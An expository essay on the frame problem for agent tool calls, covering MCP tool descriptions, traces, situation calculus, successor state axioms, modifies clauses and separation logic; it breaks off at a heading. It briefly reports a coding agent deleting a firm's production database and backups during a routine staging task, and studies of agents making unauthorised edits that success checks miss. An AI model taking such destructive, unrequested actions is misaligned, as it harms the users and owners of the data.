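# The frame problem in agent tool calls: specifying what a call leaves unchanged

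## Why saying what a call did does not say what it left alone

The frame problem is the difficulty of describing what an action leaves unchanged. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised it in 1969, in work on how a machine could reason about actions in formal logic. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, one formula gives an object's colour after it is painted, and another gives its position after it is moved. If someone paints a box blue and then moves it to the garden, the formulas prove that the box is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because they don't rule out that moving a box changes its colour. The most obvious remedy is to add formulas for what each action leaves unchanged, which takes nearly one formula for every pairing of an action with a property.

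Programmers have the same difficulty when they specify procedures, as Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1995) discuss in *On the Frame Problem in Procedure Specifications*. The difficulty has come up again with language-model agents, which choose programs to run from short written descriptions of what those programs do.

### Tools, calls and traces

An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with software that carries out its requests. A tool is a named program that the model can ask the software to run, and a tool call is one such request, with its arguments. Many applications get their tools from servers through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In the July 2026 edition, described in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), every tool has a unique name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which lists the arguments the tool accepts and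 their types. A tool may also have an output schema, which specifies the structure of the returned data, and annotations, which are hints about the tool's behaviour. The model chooses among tools based on this text and the user's request, while the tools' code stays on the server.

One of the standard's examples is a tool called `get_weather`, with the description "Get current weather information for a location" and a single text argument for the place. The model calls it with the argument "New York", and the server runs the program and returns a line of text about the temperature and a flag showing that the server reported no error. Neither the definition nor the reply has a field reserved for listing what the program changed, though a weather lookup doesn't need one.

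A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's tool calls, with their arguments and returned results. The protocol recommends that applications log tool usage for audit. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the records software emits as it runs, lists eight attributes for a tool call in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*: the kind of operation, the class of any error, the tool's name, type and description, an identifier for the call, the arguments and the result. The last two are opt-in because they can contain sensitive information, so a trace with default settings may lack both. OpenTelemetry's list of attributes, *Gen AI*, also has an entry for the definitions of all the available tools, and the sample definition consists of a name, a description and the parameters.

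Even a full trace contains only the text sent to the tool, the text it returned, and the tool author's description of it. The trace includes what happened in between only if the author wrote the tool to report that in its result.

### A file store with three tools

An invented file store shows what can go missing. It offers an agent three tools:

- `backup(f)` copies the file f to an archive.
- `clean_archive()` has the description "Remove temporary files from the archive." Its code removes the temporary files and also deletes every copy more than 30 days old. Perhaps a programmer added that step one day to save disk space and forgot to update the description.
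- `delete(f)` removes f from the store.

The state is everything a call could change, as values held at named locations. In the file store a location is a path, and its value is the content of the file there, or "absent". Write s for the state before a call, s′ for the state after it, and s(l) for the value at location l. On 5 May the store has four occupied locations, and the agent calls `clean_archive()`. Here are two states in which the store might end up:

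| Location | Before the call | Final state A | Final state B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `report.txt`, the live file | present | present | present |
| archive copy of `report.txt`, made 2 March | present | present | absent |
| archive copy of `notes.txt`, made 28 April | present | present | present |
| temporary file in the archive | present | absent | absent |

Anyone who has read the description expects state A. The code produces state B.

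A postcondition states what is true after a call has finished. The description of `clean_archive()` supplies the postcondition that s′(l) = absent for every location l of a temporary file in the archive. States A and B both satisfy it. It determines only one of the four rows. If each of the other three files can stay as it was or vanish, 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different final states satisfy the postcondition. With 10,000 other files, the number of such states has 3,011 digits.

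A frame condition is a statement of what a call leaves unchanged. The reader of the description has in mind the condition that s′(l) = s(l) for every other location l. Only A, of the eight final states, satisfies it.

The trace does not distinguish A from B either. If `clean_archive()` returns "Removed 1 temporary file", that message is true in both. Suppose the agent then tidies up the store. Its trace contains a successful `backup(report.txt)` from March, so the agent calls `delete(report.txt)`, and no copy of the report remains anywhere, even though each of the three calls matched its description.

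A similar case reached the press in April 2026. Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, wrote that a coding agent had deleted the firm's production database and all its volume-level backups "in a single API call" to the company's infrastructure provider. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reproduced his post. The agent had been working on a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system used for testing. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* put the outage at 30 hours. This is one party's account of an event open to dispute, and it does not establish what the provider had told its customers about backups. But it does show that the harm from a destructive call can depend heavily on whether the call deletes the backups as well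 as the original.

The footprint of a call is the part of the state that it reads or writes. *Footprints in Local Reasoning* (Raza and Gardner, 2009) uses the word for the part of a resource, such as memory, that a program accesses. `clean_archive()` reads the list of files in the archive and the date of each copy, and it writes to the temporary files and the old copies. Someone working from its description would leave the old copies out of the footprint. The footprint also varies with the state. If every copy in the archive is less than 30 days old, the same code writes only to the temporary files.

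"Everything else stayed the same" has no definite meaning until someone fixes a vocabulary, the set of locations and properties that a specification or check can mention. Suppose that, in the file store example, `clean_archive()` also made every remaining copy readable by anyone in the company. A tester who compared names and contents before and after would find no difference in those copies, because the comparison's vocabulary does not include permissions.

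A vocabulary can also be too wide. Removing a temporary file increases the free space on the disk and alters the date on which the archive folder last changed, so a frame condition that covered those two properties would be false even if `clean_archive()` did exactly what it reported. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an extreme example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on. Switching off the fridge then changes a property of every particle in the universe. Nobody would put fridgeons in a specification, but it is hard to state a principle that excludes them, and anyone writing a frame condition has to make many more realistic choices of the same kind. For example, a file's last-opened date probably doesn't count as part of the file for a backup tool, but probably does for a tool that handles legal evidence.

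### Checking an effect and checking a non-effect

To check the postcondition of `clean_archive()`, a tester lists the archive once, after the call, and looks for temporary files. To check the frame condition, the tester has to read every other location both before and after the call, because "unchanged" is a relation between two states. Without the earlier reading, the tester can't tell whether a missing March copy was deleted or never existed.

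Suppose the store has 10,000 other fields and the call changed one of them. A tester who has a record of the earlier state and compares 100 fields picked at random has a 1% chance of finding the change. For a 95% chance, she would have to compare 9,500 fields. If the call changed 10 fields, a sample of 100 has about a 9.6% chance of including at least one of them, and if it changed 100 fields, about a 64% chance. Sampling therefore works fairly well for detecting a tool that damages a whole table, but it is close to useless for detecting one that removes a single backup.

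A sensible tester would first check the things near the intended effect rather than sample at random. For `clean_archive()`, a quick look at the rest of the archive would be enough. This works only as far as she can guess what the code might do, and her guesses are worst for the effects that nobody expected.

*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) provides some direct evidence that checks on effects miss damage in this way. The study had agents work on business records and compared the whole state before and after each run. On three models held back for confirmation, the main task produced 20 damage events. In 18 of these, the agent left the status field alone and edited something else, such as the description, the closing notes, the implementation plan or a work note on an incident. The test environment's own success check passed all 18 runs. The paper's explanation is that people write goal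 checks against the fields the goal mentions, while the damage "lives everywhere else". Twenty events from one task are too few and too particular to give a general rate. The agents also made the edits themselves, so the result is evidence about what the check covers and not about whether tool descriptions are accurate.

### Stated, true, detectable

Three questions about a frame condition are easy to run together: whether anyone stated it, whether it is true, and whether anyone could tell.

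`clean_archive()` has no stated frame condition, and at least one real tool has the same gap. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) audits environments used to test agents. The auditors wrote a contract for each tool in two of the benchmarks. A contract is a machine-checkable statement of what must hold before and after a call, and theirs could include frame clauses, which require state outside the advertised effect to stay unchanged. They recorded the source text for each clause, if there was any. They had none for the two frame clauses they wrote for `refuel_data`, a tool in tau2-bench, so they assigned the meaning themselves. They used this tool to illustrate their method, and a single example is little evidence of how common the gap is.

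Stating a frame condition does not make it true. If a developer added "All other files stay as they are" to the description of `clean_archive()` without changing the code, the sentence would be false, because the tool also deletes copies older than 30 days. A frame condition can also be true without being written down, as when the code of `delete(f)` removes f and touches nothing else. To be true, a frame condition must hold in every state the tool may meet. A tester could run `clean_archive()` on a fresh archive, where no copy is older than 30 days, compare every location, and find that only the temporary files have gone, but would be wrong to conclude that the tool never deletes anything else.

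A true frame condition also does not show that the user authorised the call's changes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses the term "collateral damage" for writes that an agent makes during an ordinary task and that the user did not authorise. If a user asks an agent to delete `notes.txt` and it calls `delete(report.txt)`, that is collateral damage, even though the tool did exactly what its description says. Conversely, a user short of disk space might be glad that `clean_archive()` deleted the old copies, but the deletion would still be an undeclared effect, meaning a change that the tool's description does not mention.

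Whether an observer can detect an unintended change depends on how much of the state they can see, and in a laboratory it can be possible to see all of it. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of agents on business software, runs each task in its own sandbox and computes the full difference between the initial and final states, including every row the agent inserted, deleted or updated in any table. The evaluators list the changes the task calls for, and the agent scores zero if it makes any other change, however much of the work it got right. The evaluators therefore do not have to list everything that should stay the same.

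When a before-and-after comparison shows no difference, either nothing changed or the change happened somewhere the comparison does not cover. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), the researchers compare data, user roles and access rights, settings, and metadata such as how long the database keeps its records. They never accept the agent's own account as evidence. Before the experiment, they damaged each type of database on purpose and required the comparison to detect the damage. This precaution is a good one, but it tests only for the kinds of damage that the researchers thought to inject.

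Both teams owned their state and could read all of it before and after. The owner of a live file store may have no earlier reading to compare against, and colleagues may keep saving files while the agent works, so a plain comparison would mix their changes with the agent's.

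## The frame problem in logics of action

McCarthy and Hayes (1969) ran into the frame problem in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* while trying to prove that one person could telephone another. They had in mind a program that would choose its actions by proving in a formal language that a strategy achieves a goal, so they needed a notation for actions and their results.

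Their notation is the situation calculus. A situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody could write one out in full, so users of the calculus state only some facts about it. A fluent is a property that can differ from one situation to another. For example, `raining(x, s)` is true if it is raining at place x in situation s. The function `result` takes a person, an action and a situation and gives the situation that follows. With a single agent the person can be omitted, so here `result(a, s)` is the situation that follows action a in situation s.

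An effect axiom is a formula that describes what an action brings about. In one of McCarthy and Hayes's examples, if a person is at a safe and has a key that fits it, then the safe is open in the situation that results from the person opening it with that key.

In the telephone example, the strategy is to look up the other person's number in the phone book and then dial it. The premises are that the caller has a telephone and a phone book, and that the other person is listed in the book and is at home. One effect axiom is that someone who looks up a listed number then knows it. Another is that dialling the number of a person who is at home, on a telephone one has, leads to a conversation. It doesn't follow that the two people end up in conversation. The dialling axiom applies only if the caller still has the telephone and the other person is still at home after the lookup, but the premises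 cover only the situation before it. The axioms don't rule out that looking up a number makes the telephone disappear.

McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by rewriting the look-up axiom to also state that the caller keeps his possessions and the other person stays where he is. They called these additions "quite ad hoc".

### Why effect axioms leave everything else open

The file store has the same hole. Let InArchive(f, s) mean that the file f has a copy in the archive in situation s. The tool `backup(f)` has a short effect axiom:

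InArchive(f, result(backup(f), s))

Suppose `report.txt` has a copy in the archive and the agent calls `backup(notes.txt)`. The copy of the report would normally survive, but this doesn't follow from the axioms. A formula follows from a set of axioms only if it is true in every model of them, that is, in every arrangement of situations that satisfies them. In one model, `backup(notes.txt)` adds a copy of the notes and deletes the copy of the report. This satisfies the effect axiom, which concerns only the file being backed up. The axiom is also satisfied when the copy of the report survives, so it doesn't follow that the copy disappears either.

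A frame axiom closes this particular hole:

InArchive(f, s) → InArchive(f, result(backup(g), s))

If f has a copy in the archive, it still has one after a backup of any file g. The problem is the number of such frame axioms. McCarthy and Hayes remarked that with n actions and m fluents one "might have to write down mn such conditions". The exact number is a little lower, since an action needs no frame axiom for a fluent it changes.

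Suppose an agent has 50 tools and its specification has 200 fluents, which is modest for business software. That gives 50 × 200 = 10,000 tool-fluent pairs. If each tool changes three fluents, 150 of the pairs need effect axioms and the other 9,850 need frame axioms. Some authors count two frame axioms per pair, because a fluent can stay true or stay false. *Deriving Procedural and Warning Instructions from Device and Environment Models* accordingly gives the number as about 2 × A × F for A actions and F fluents, which would be roughly 20,000 here. At one axiom per pair, a developer who adds a fifty-first tool must write nearly 200 more frame axioms.

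A computer can easily store 20,000 short formulas. The difficulty is that each one is a claim about how some piece of code behaves, and somebody has to get it right. A formula can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the code. In *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, Schubert (1990) pointed out that the telephone axioms are rather implausible in a world with several agents, because the other person may well go out while the caller is reading the phone book.

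McCarthy and Hayes suggested a way to avoid writing all this down, and it gave the problem its name. They proposed attaching a number of fluents to a "frame" and describing each action by the fluents it changes, with all the others "being presumed unchanged". They compared this to assignment in a programming language. The statement location(p) := y changes one variable, and a reader knows from the general meaning of assignment that the others stay the same. They did not develop the idea further in that paper.

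### Persistence as a default

The common sense law of inertia is the presumption that a property stays as it was unless there is evidence that something changed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical frame problem as the task of formalising this law. Classical logic is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion, so it can't express the law.

An author who has read only the description of `clean_archive()` should conclude from the law that the copies of other files survive. When she learns what the code does, she should give up that conclusion for the old copies. Classical logic doesn't allow this, because she can still prove anything she could prove before. She could write the exceptions into the law, but then she'd need all of them in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is an object moved into a pot of paint. Moving things doesn't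 usually change their colour, and an author who hadn't thought of paint pots should still be able to use the rule for everything else.

Researchers built nonmonotonic logics, in which a new premise can cancel an old conclusion. *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) describes John McCarthy's proposal, which starts with a single persistence axiom. Under this axiom, a fact that is true before an event is also true after it, unless the fact is abnormal with respect to that event in that situation. The reasoner considers only models in which the set of abnormal cases is minimal, meaning that removing any case would violate an axiom. A conclusion follows if it is true in all the minimal models. McCarthy called this technique circumscription. The hope was that minimising abnormality would minimise change, so that one axiom could replace thousands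 of frame axioms.

Hanks and McDermott tested this hope on a simple example, now known as the Yale shooting problem. A person is alive at first. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots him. Besides the persistence axiom, there are two axioms about these actions. The first is that a gun is loaded after anyone loads it. The second is that a person shot with a loaded gun is dead afterwards, and that this shooting is abnormal with respect to his staying alive. The question is whether these axioms imply that the person dies.

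In the intended model, the gun stays loaded during the wait and the shot kills the person. The only abnormal case is the person's change from alive to dead. But the axioms also have a model in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, and that change is the only abnormal case. The person then survives, which is normal when the gun is unloaded. Neither model's set of abnormal cases contains the other's, and neither case can be removed without breaking an axiom, so both models are minimal. Since the person dies in one and lives in the other, his death doesn't follow. It follows only that either he died or the gun somehow became unloaded.

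Nothing in the story would cause the gun to unload itself. Minimisation still allows it because the abnormal case during the wait avoids another one later, and the method does not distinguish changes that have a cause from those that don't.

The same thing happens with files. Suppose the store had a tool `restore(f)` that brings back a missing file if the archive has a copy of it. `report.txt` is missing but has a copy in the archive, and the agent calls a harmless `list_files()` and then `restore(report.txt)`. In one minimal model, the report comes back. In another, the copy vanishes while the agent is listing files, and the report stays missing. An author who relies on minimising change therefore can't prove that the report will come back.

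Hanks and McDermott found the same failure in the other nonmonotonic logics they examined, and concluded that these were "inherently incapable" of this kind of default reasoning. This was too pessimistic about the field as a whole, because researchers have since found several workable solutions. But the failure does show that a general preference for less change is not enough, and that a reasoner also needs to know which actions can cause which changes.

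### One axiom for each fluent

Schubert proposed writing that knowledge down directly, in a form that Andrew Haas had used in 1987. In his example, a robot can walk, paint things, and pick up, put down or drop objects, one action at a time. If the robot was holding an object and no longer is, then it must have put the object down or dropped it. Schubert called such a formula an explanation closure axiom, because it gives every possible explanation for one type of change. If the robot walked across the room, then it neither put the object down nor dropped it, so it is still holding the object, and no frame axiom about walking is needed. According to Schubert, the formula stays short because few actions typically change a given fluent, even though each action leaves many fluents unchanged.

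Ray Reiter turned this into a procedure in *The frame problem in the situation calculus* (1991), and called it "a simple solution (sometimes)" in the subtitle. According to *Reasoning about Action* (2011), he combined Edwin Pednault's systematic method for generating frame axioms with the quantification over actions that Haas and Schubert had used. For any fluent F, the derivation takes four steps.

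1. Collect everything that makes F true, as a condition γ⁺(a, s) on the action and the situation. This gives γ⁺(a, s) → F(result(a, s)).
2. Collect everything that makes F false, as a condition γ⁻(a, s). This gives γ⁻(a, s) → ¬F(result(a, s)).
3. Assume that both collections are complete. If F goes from false to true, then γ⁺(a, s) was satisfied, and if F goes from true to false, then γ⁻(a, s) was satisfied.
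4. Combine these into one formula, the successor state axiom for F:

F(result(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

In words, F is true after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was true already and the action did not make it false.

To check that step 4 follows, first suppose that its right-hand side is true. If γ⁺(a, s) is satisfied, F is true after the action by step 1. If instead F was true and γ⁻(a, s) is not satisfied, F stays true, because by step 3 it can become false only through γ⁻. Now suppose that F is true after the action. By step 2, γ⁻(a, s) was not satisfied. If F was true before, the second half of the right-hand side is true. If F was false before, step 3 requires γ⁺(a, s). The axioms must also state that actions with different names are different actions. Otherwise, a proof could not rule out that walking and dropping something are the same action.

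There are 200 successor state axioms for the 50 tools and 200 fluents, and they mention tools 150 times in total. At least 50 fluents therefore have no tool on their lists, and their axioms reduce to F(result(a, s)) ↔ F(s). So few formulas are enough because the variable a ranges over every action, including those the formula never names. All 9,850 frame axioms follow from the 200 formulas, so no one has to write them.

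Reiter's situations also differ from those of 1969. In a 1997 debate in the Electronic News Journal on Reasoning about Actions and Change, he insisted that a situation is a finite sequence of actions, a history and not a state. On this view, two different sequences of calls lead to two different situations even if every file ends up the same. A situation in this sense is close to the list of calls in an agent's trace. A reasoner can turn a question about the world after a sequence of calls into a question about the world before the first one by working backwards, call by call. This procedure is called regression, and it requires only the initial facts, the successor state axioms and the list of calls.

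Planning programs achieved a similar economy in a different way. STRIPS, a planner from the early 1970s, represented the world as a list of simple facts. Each action specified which facts to add and which to delete, and the program left the rest of the list unchanged. Drew McDermott called this the "sleeping dog" strategy. Schubert showed that the strategy is logically sound if explanation closure axioms justify it. Those axioms have to be true, and a planner with an incomplete delete list will keep facts that an action has made false.

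### Leaving an effect off the list

Now take the fluent InArchive(f, s) and suppose that each file has at most one copy in the archive. An author who works from the descriptions of the three tools finds one thing that makes the fluent true, `backup(f)`. She finds nothing that makes it false. `delete(f)` removes the live file and not the copy, and the description of `clean_archive()` mentions only temporary files. With γ⁻ empty, her successor state axiom is:

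InArchive(f, result(a, s)) ↔ a = backup(f) ∨ InArchive(f, s)

According to this axiom, once a file has a copy in the archive it has one for ever. An author who had read the code would have written:

InArchive(f, result(a, s)) ↔ a = backup(f) ∨ (InArchive(f, s) ∧ ¬(a = clean_archive() ∧ Old(f, s)))

Here Old(f, s) means that the copy of f is more than 30 days old in situation s.

On 5 May, the copy of `report.txt` is 64 days old and the copy of `notes.txt` is 7 days old when the agent calls `clean_archive()`. For this call and `report.txt`, the right-hand side of the shorter axiom is true because the report had a copy before the call, so the axiom wrongly implies that the report still has one afterward. The longer axiom gives the correct answer for both files, since Old is true of the copy of `report.txt` and false of the copy of `notes.txt`.

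How much an omission costs depends on the style of specification:

| What the author wrote | What follows about the report's copy after `clean_archive()` |
| --- | --- |
| Effect axioms from the descriptions, and no frame axioms | Nothing either way |
| The same, with frame axioms for every pair except `clean_archive()` and InArchive | Nothing either way |
| Successor state axiom without `clean_archive()` | The copy is still there (false) |
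| Successor state axiom with `clean_archive()` | The copy is gone (true) |

In the first two rows, the axioms leave open what the author doesn't know. Someone who tries to prove that it is safe to delete the live report will fail, and may then check the archive. In the third row, the proof succeeds. The formula that misleads her looks normal and doesn't mention `clean_archive()`, so rereading it would give her no reason to suspect that tool. Anyone who checked an agent's trace against these axioms would be misled in the same way.

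The shorter axioms depend on the completeness assumption in step 3 of the derivation, which amounts to a claim about all 10,000 pairs of a tool and a fluent. Reiter's recipe spares the author from writing the 9,850 frame axioms, but the author must still be right about what each tool leaves unchanged. When a developer adds a fifty-first tool that changes three fluents, she has to edit three axioms. If she overlooks one, she gets no warning, and the old axiom wrongly implies that the new tool leaves that fluent unchanged.

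She also cannot fix the mistake by adding what she has learned. Suppose she keeps the shorter axiom and adds the correct effect axiom that `clean_archive()` removes old copies. She can now prove both that the report's copy is in the archive and that it isn't. In classical logic a contradiction entails every formula, so the axioms are useless until she withdraws the old one and writes another. In a nonmonotonic logic, the new premise would have cancelled the old conclusion.

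An incomplete list also misleads anyone who reasons backwards from a change to its cause. Suppose the store also had a tool, `purge(f)`, that deletes the archive copy of f, and the author wrongly listed it as the only action that makes InArchive false. An administrator finds that the report's copy disappeared during a single call whose name is missing from the log. He can prove from the completeness assumption that the call was `purge(report.txt)`, and he may look for whoever made it.

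Schubert's version can allow for uncertain effects, which a plain conversion of effect axioms into successor state axioms can't. His example is a robot that drops an object of unknown fragility. The axiom writer doesn't know whether the object will break, but she can still write that if an object breaks, the robot must have dropped it. After a drop, neither "broken" nor "not broken" follows, "and that is as it should be". After a walk, it does follow that the object hasn't broken. A cautious axiom writer could do the same for the file store, writing that if a copy disappears from the archive, the call was `clean_archive()`, without specifying when that call removes a copy. She could no longer prove that the copy of `notes.txt` survives a clean-up, but she could still prove that it survives backups and deletions of live files. Programmers use lists of what a procedure may modify for the same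 purpose, and these lists also leave open whether a listed item changes.

Even a perfect list of tool effects may miss some changes to the store, because tools are not the only things that change it. Lecture slides by Brachman and Levesque (2005) list what the basic situation calculus leaves out, including time, concurrent actions, and hidden actions from outside. All three matter here. The fluent Old becomes true as days pass, without any call, so it has no proper successor state axiom unless every call carries a date from which the copy's age can be worked out. A colleague may empty the archive by hand, or a nightly script may do so automatically. Schubert restricted his claims to "causally insulated, predictable worlds" and thought his approach might be limited by the lack of a uniform way to decide which agents can affect which fluents.

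The Stanford Encyclopedia calls the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved", and lecture notes from York University call the representational problem solved for domains where actions are deterministic. Both verdicts are fair if "solved" means that researchers know how to derive a short account of non-effects from a complete account of effects, which a tool's user seldom has.

### Indirect effects

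A ramification is an indirect effect of an action, one that follows from some rule or mechanism rather than from the action's own description. In Schubert's example, moving the bottom object in a stack also changes the location of the top one. Logicians often express the rule behind a ramification as a state constraint, a formula that must be true in every situation.

For the file store, let Live(f, s) mean that f is in the store itself, and let Recoverable(f, s) mean that a user could still get hold of f somehow. The two are connected by a constraint:

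Recoverable(f, s) ↔ Live(f, s) ∨ InArchive(f, s)

No tool description mentions recoverability, so a separate successor state axiom for Recoverable based on the descriptions will include nothing that makes it false. If the agent then deletes a live file that has no copy, the axiom implies that the file is still recoverable, but the constraint implies that it is not. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* gives the general reason, which is that constraints can implicitly contain effect axioms, making the completeness assumption false. Here the author can easily fix the problem by dropping the successor state axiom and treating the constraint as a definition, so that Recoverable always gets its value from the other two fluents.

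Constraints that run in only one direction are harder. Suppose people can create shared links to files, and the store requires every link to point to a live file (Link(f, s) → Live(f, s)). If an agent calls `delete(f)` on a file with a link, the store could satisfy the constraint either by removing the link too or by refusing the call. Relational databases offer the same choice when rows in one table refer to rows in another. One setting deletes the referring rows along with the row they refer to, and another rejects the deletion. The constraint is the same formula in both cases, so it doesn't determine the effect of the call. The formula also allows a third possibility, that creating a link to a missing file brings the file back. To exclude that, the specification also has to state which changes cause which.

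Once she knows that deleting a file removes its links, she can add `delete(f)` to the list of actions that make Link false, and the successor state axiom is correct again. The list can later become incomplete without any change to the tool's code or description. For example, if an administrator adds a comments table and sets it to delete a file's comments along with the file, `delete(f)` has a new effect.

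Philosophers took up a broader question under the same name. Daniel Dennett asked how a creature with many beliefs can keep them roughly accurate when it acts. Jerry Fodor asked how a robot could tell which of its beliefs to reconsider, and he compared this to Hamlet's problem of "when to stop thinking". Fodor thought that anything might turn out to be relevant, but this is still disputed.

### Preconditions that nobody wrote down

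The qualification problem concerns the conditions under which an action works. McCarthy and Hayes noticed it in the same telephone example. Looking up the number might fail because someone has torn out the page or inked over the entry, or because the caller is blind. Dialling might fail because the phone system is out of order. They could add a condition to exclude each of these failures, but they could always think of more. They tentatively proposed an operator, "normally", to express that dialling normally leads to a conversation. A reasoner could then conclude that it probably would, unless its premises included the fact that the phone system was broken. They warned that these ideas "may prove useless".

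Reiter's framework gives each action a precondition axiom, which states when the action is possible. The effect axioms apply only under those conditions. The precondition axiom is a complete list, so, like the lists of effects, it can be wrong if it omits something. If the axiom for `backup(f)` requires only that f exists, the axioms imply that the archive has a copy after every backup of an existing file, including one that failed because the disk was full.

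A precondition missing from a tool's description is easier to catch than a missing effect. If `backup(f)` fails because the disk is full, the server may return an error, and the user has a reason to look for the copy they wanted. If `clean_archive()` deletes the report's copy from March along with the temporary files, the call finishes without an error, and a user who only wanted to remove temporary files doesn't have the same reason to look for that copy.

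## Modifies clauses and the frame rule of separation logic

Programmers who verify software prove that a procedure's code meets its specification, usually with a program that checks the proof. The specification normally has a precondition, which the caller must make true before the call, and a postcondition. Borgida and colleagues pointed out in 1995 that specifications written this way have no easy way to express that a procedure changes only what it has to. In their examples, the specifications became long and hard to change. They found the problem worst in object-oriented programs, where a subclass inherits its parent's procedures and adds properties that the parent's postconditions never mention.

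Adding "and nothing else changes" to a postcondition doesn't help much. Suppose the file store had a tool `sync(f)` with the postcondition that the live file f and its archive copy are identical. Copying either one over the other would satisfy this and change nothing else, so the author still has to state which of the two may change.

Borgida and colleagues borrowed explanation closure axioms, which Schubert had used for his robot. These axioms list what may change each property, and writing the list can remind an author of effects she forgot to specify. Borgida and colleagues also suggested an algorithm that generates the axioms from preconditions and postconditions in a restricted language. As with successor state axioms, the result is only as accurate as the list.

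### Two defaults for what a specification omits

Specification languages also need a default for the variables that a specification doesn't mention, and two opposite defaults are in use. In TLA+, Leslie Lamport's language for specifying whole systems, an unmentioned variable may take any value. A TLA+ author describes a step of the system with a formula in which `archive` stands for the value before the step and `archive'` for the value after it. If the file store has two variables, `files` and `archive`, each giving the content for every path or "absent", a backup looks like this:

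```
Backup(f) ==
    /\ archive' = [archive EXCEPT ![f] = files[f]]
    /\ UNCHANGED files
```

The first line after the name means that the new archive equals the old one except at f. The last line is short for `files' = files`. Without it, the formula would still be true of a backup that wiped every live file, because a formula restricts only the variables it mentions. The standard model checker for TLA+ reports an error when a step leaves a variable's next value undefined, so running it will usually reveal the omission. An author who adds a third variable for file permissions has to revise the formula for every kind of step.

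The other default is that an unmentioned location may not change. JML, a specification language for Java, and Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, both work this way once the author has written a list of what a procedure may modify. Here is a Dafny specification for the same backup, as a method of an object that has the fields `files` and `archive`:

```
method Backup(f: string)
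    requires f in files
    modifies this
    ensures archive == old(archive)[f := old(files[f])]
```

The `modifies` clause allows changes to any field of `this` but to no other object that existed before the call. This is probably broader than the author intended. `files` is also a field of `this`, so a caller can't prove from this specification that a backup leaves the live files unchanged. The author can either narrow the clause to the `archive` field or add the postcondition `files == old(files)`, which is the kind of frame condition the clause was meant to make unnecessary.

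The languages also differ in their defaults. Without the clause, a Dafny method cannot change any existing object, while a JML method may assign to anything.

A forgotten UNCHANGED leaves a TLA+ formula true but weak, as missing frame axioms do. Omitting a location from a modifies clause can make the clause false, like omitting a tool from a successor state axiom. Dafny's verifier catches a missing location by checking every assignment in the method's body, and the modifies clauses of any methods it calls, against the method's own clause. If `clean_archive()` were a Dafny method whose clause covered only the temporary files, the verifier would reject the line that deletes old copies. The verifier needs the code to do this, and the reader of a tool description doesn't have it. If the specification has no variable for file permissions, neither TLA+'s default nor Dafny's applies to them.

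### Dynamic frames

A fixed list of locations doesn't work well for data structures that grow. Suppose a programmer writes a queue as a chain of nodes. The method that adds an item has to modify the last node, so its modifies clause should cover that node. But the number of nodes changes as the program runs, and the queue's users aren't supposed to know that there are nodes.

In 2006 Ioannis Kassios proposed dynamic frames as a way around this. A dynamic frame is a variable in the specification whose value is a set of locations. The queue's frame contains the nodes it currently uses, and the method may modify only the locations in that frame. The specification also requires that the frame grow only by newly allocated locations. If two queues have disjoint frames and the program adds an item to one of them, the other keeps its contents and the frames stay disjoint, so the same reasoning applies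 to the next call.

Dafny programmers commonly do this with a ghost field, which the verifier uses and the compiler removes. Banerjee, Naumann and Rosenberg built a logic around the same idea in 2013. Its ghost variables hold regions, which are finite sets of object references, and its frame conditions use these to specify what a command may read, write and allocate.

With dynamic frames, specification writers have to update the sets of memory locations and state explicitly which of them are disjoint. Separation logic makes disjointness part of the meaning of a logical connective.

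### The heap and the separating conjunction

According to O'Hearn's *A Primer on Separation Logic (and Automatic Program Verification and Analysis)* (2012), separation logic came out of work by John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn, Hongseok Yang and Samin Ishtiaq around 2000. The version described here is the one Reynolds surveyed in *Separation Logic* (2002).

A state consists of a store, which gives the value of each program variable, and a heap, which gives the contents of a finite set of memory addresses. If x has the value 10 in the store, and address 10 contains 3 in the heap, then x points to a cell that contains 3. The command `[x] := 4` writes 4 into the cell that x points to, and `v := [x]` reads that cell into the variable v. Other commands allocate and dispose of cells. A command faults, meaning that it aborts with a memory error, if it reads, writes or disposes of an address that isn't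 in the heap.

An assertion is a formula about the store and the heap. Four kinds are enough for what follows:

- emp means that the heap is empty.
- x ↦ 3 means that the heap consists of exactly one cell, at address x, and that the cell contains 3. Writing x ↦ − leaves the contents open.
- x ↪ 3 means that the heap contains such a cell, possibly among others.
- P * R, the separating conjunction, means that the heap can be split into two parts with no address in common, such that P is true of one part and R is true of the other.

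Suppose x = 10, y = 11, and the heap has exactly two cells, with 3 at address 10 and 7 at address 11. Then x ↦ 3 * y ↦ 7 is true. The ordinary conjunction x ↦ 3 ∧ y ↦ 7 is false, because each half requires the whole heap to be a single cell. x ↦ 1 * x ↦ 1 is false in every heap, since the cell at x can't be in both parts of the heap.

Reynolds motivates the separating conjunction with a program that reverses a list in place. The program works with two lists and malfunctions if they share a cell. In ordinary logic, the proof needs a formula stating that no cell is reachable from both. If the program should also leave a third list unchanged, the proof needs further formulas to keep that list separate from the other two. Ten lists make 45 pairs to keep separate. With the separating conjunction, written as a star, the proof needs the descriptions of the ten lists with nine stars between them.

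### Why ordinary conjunction fails

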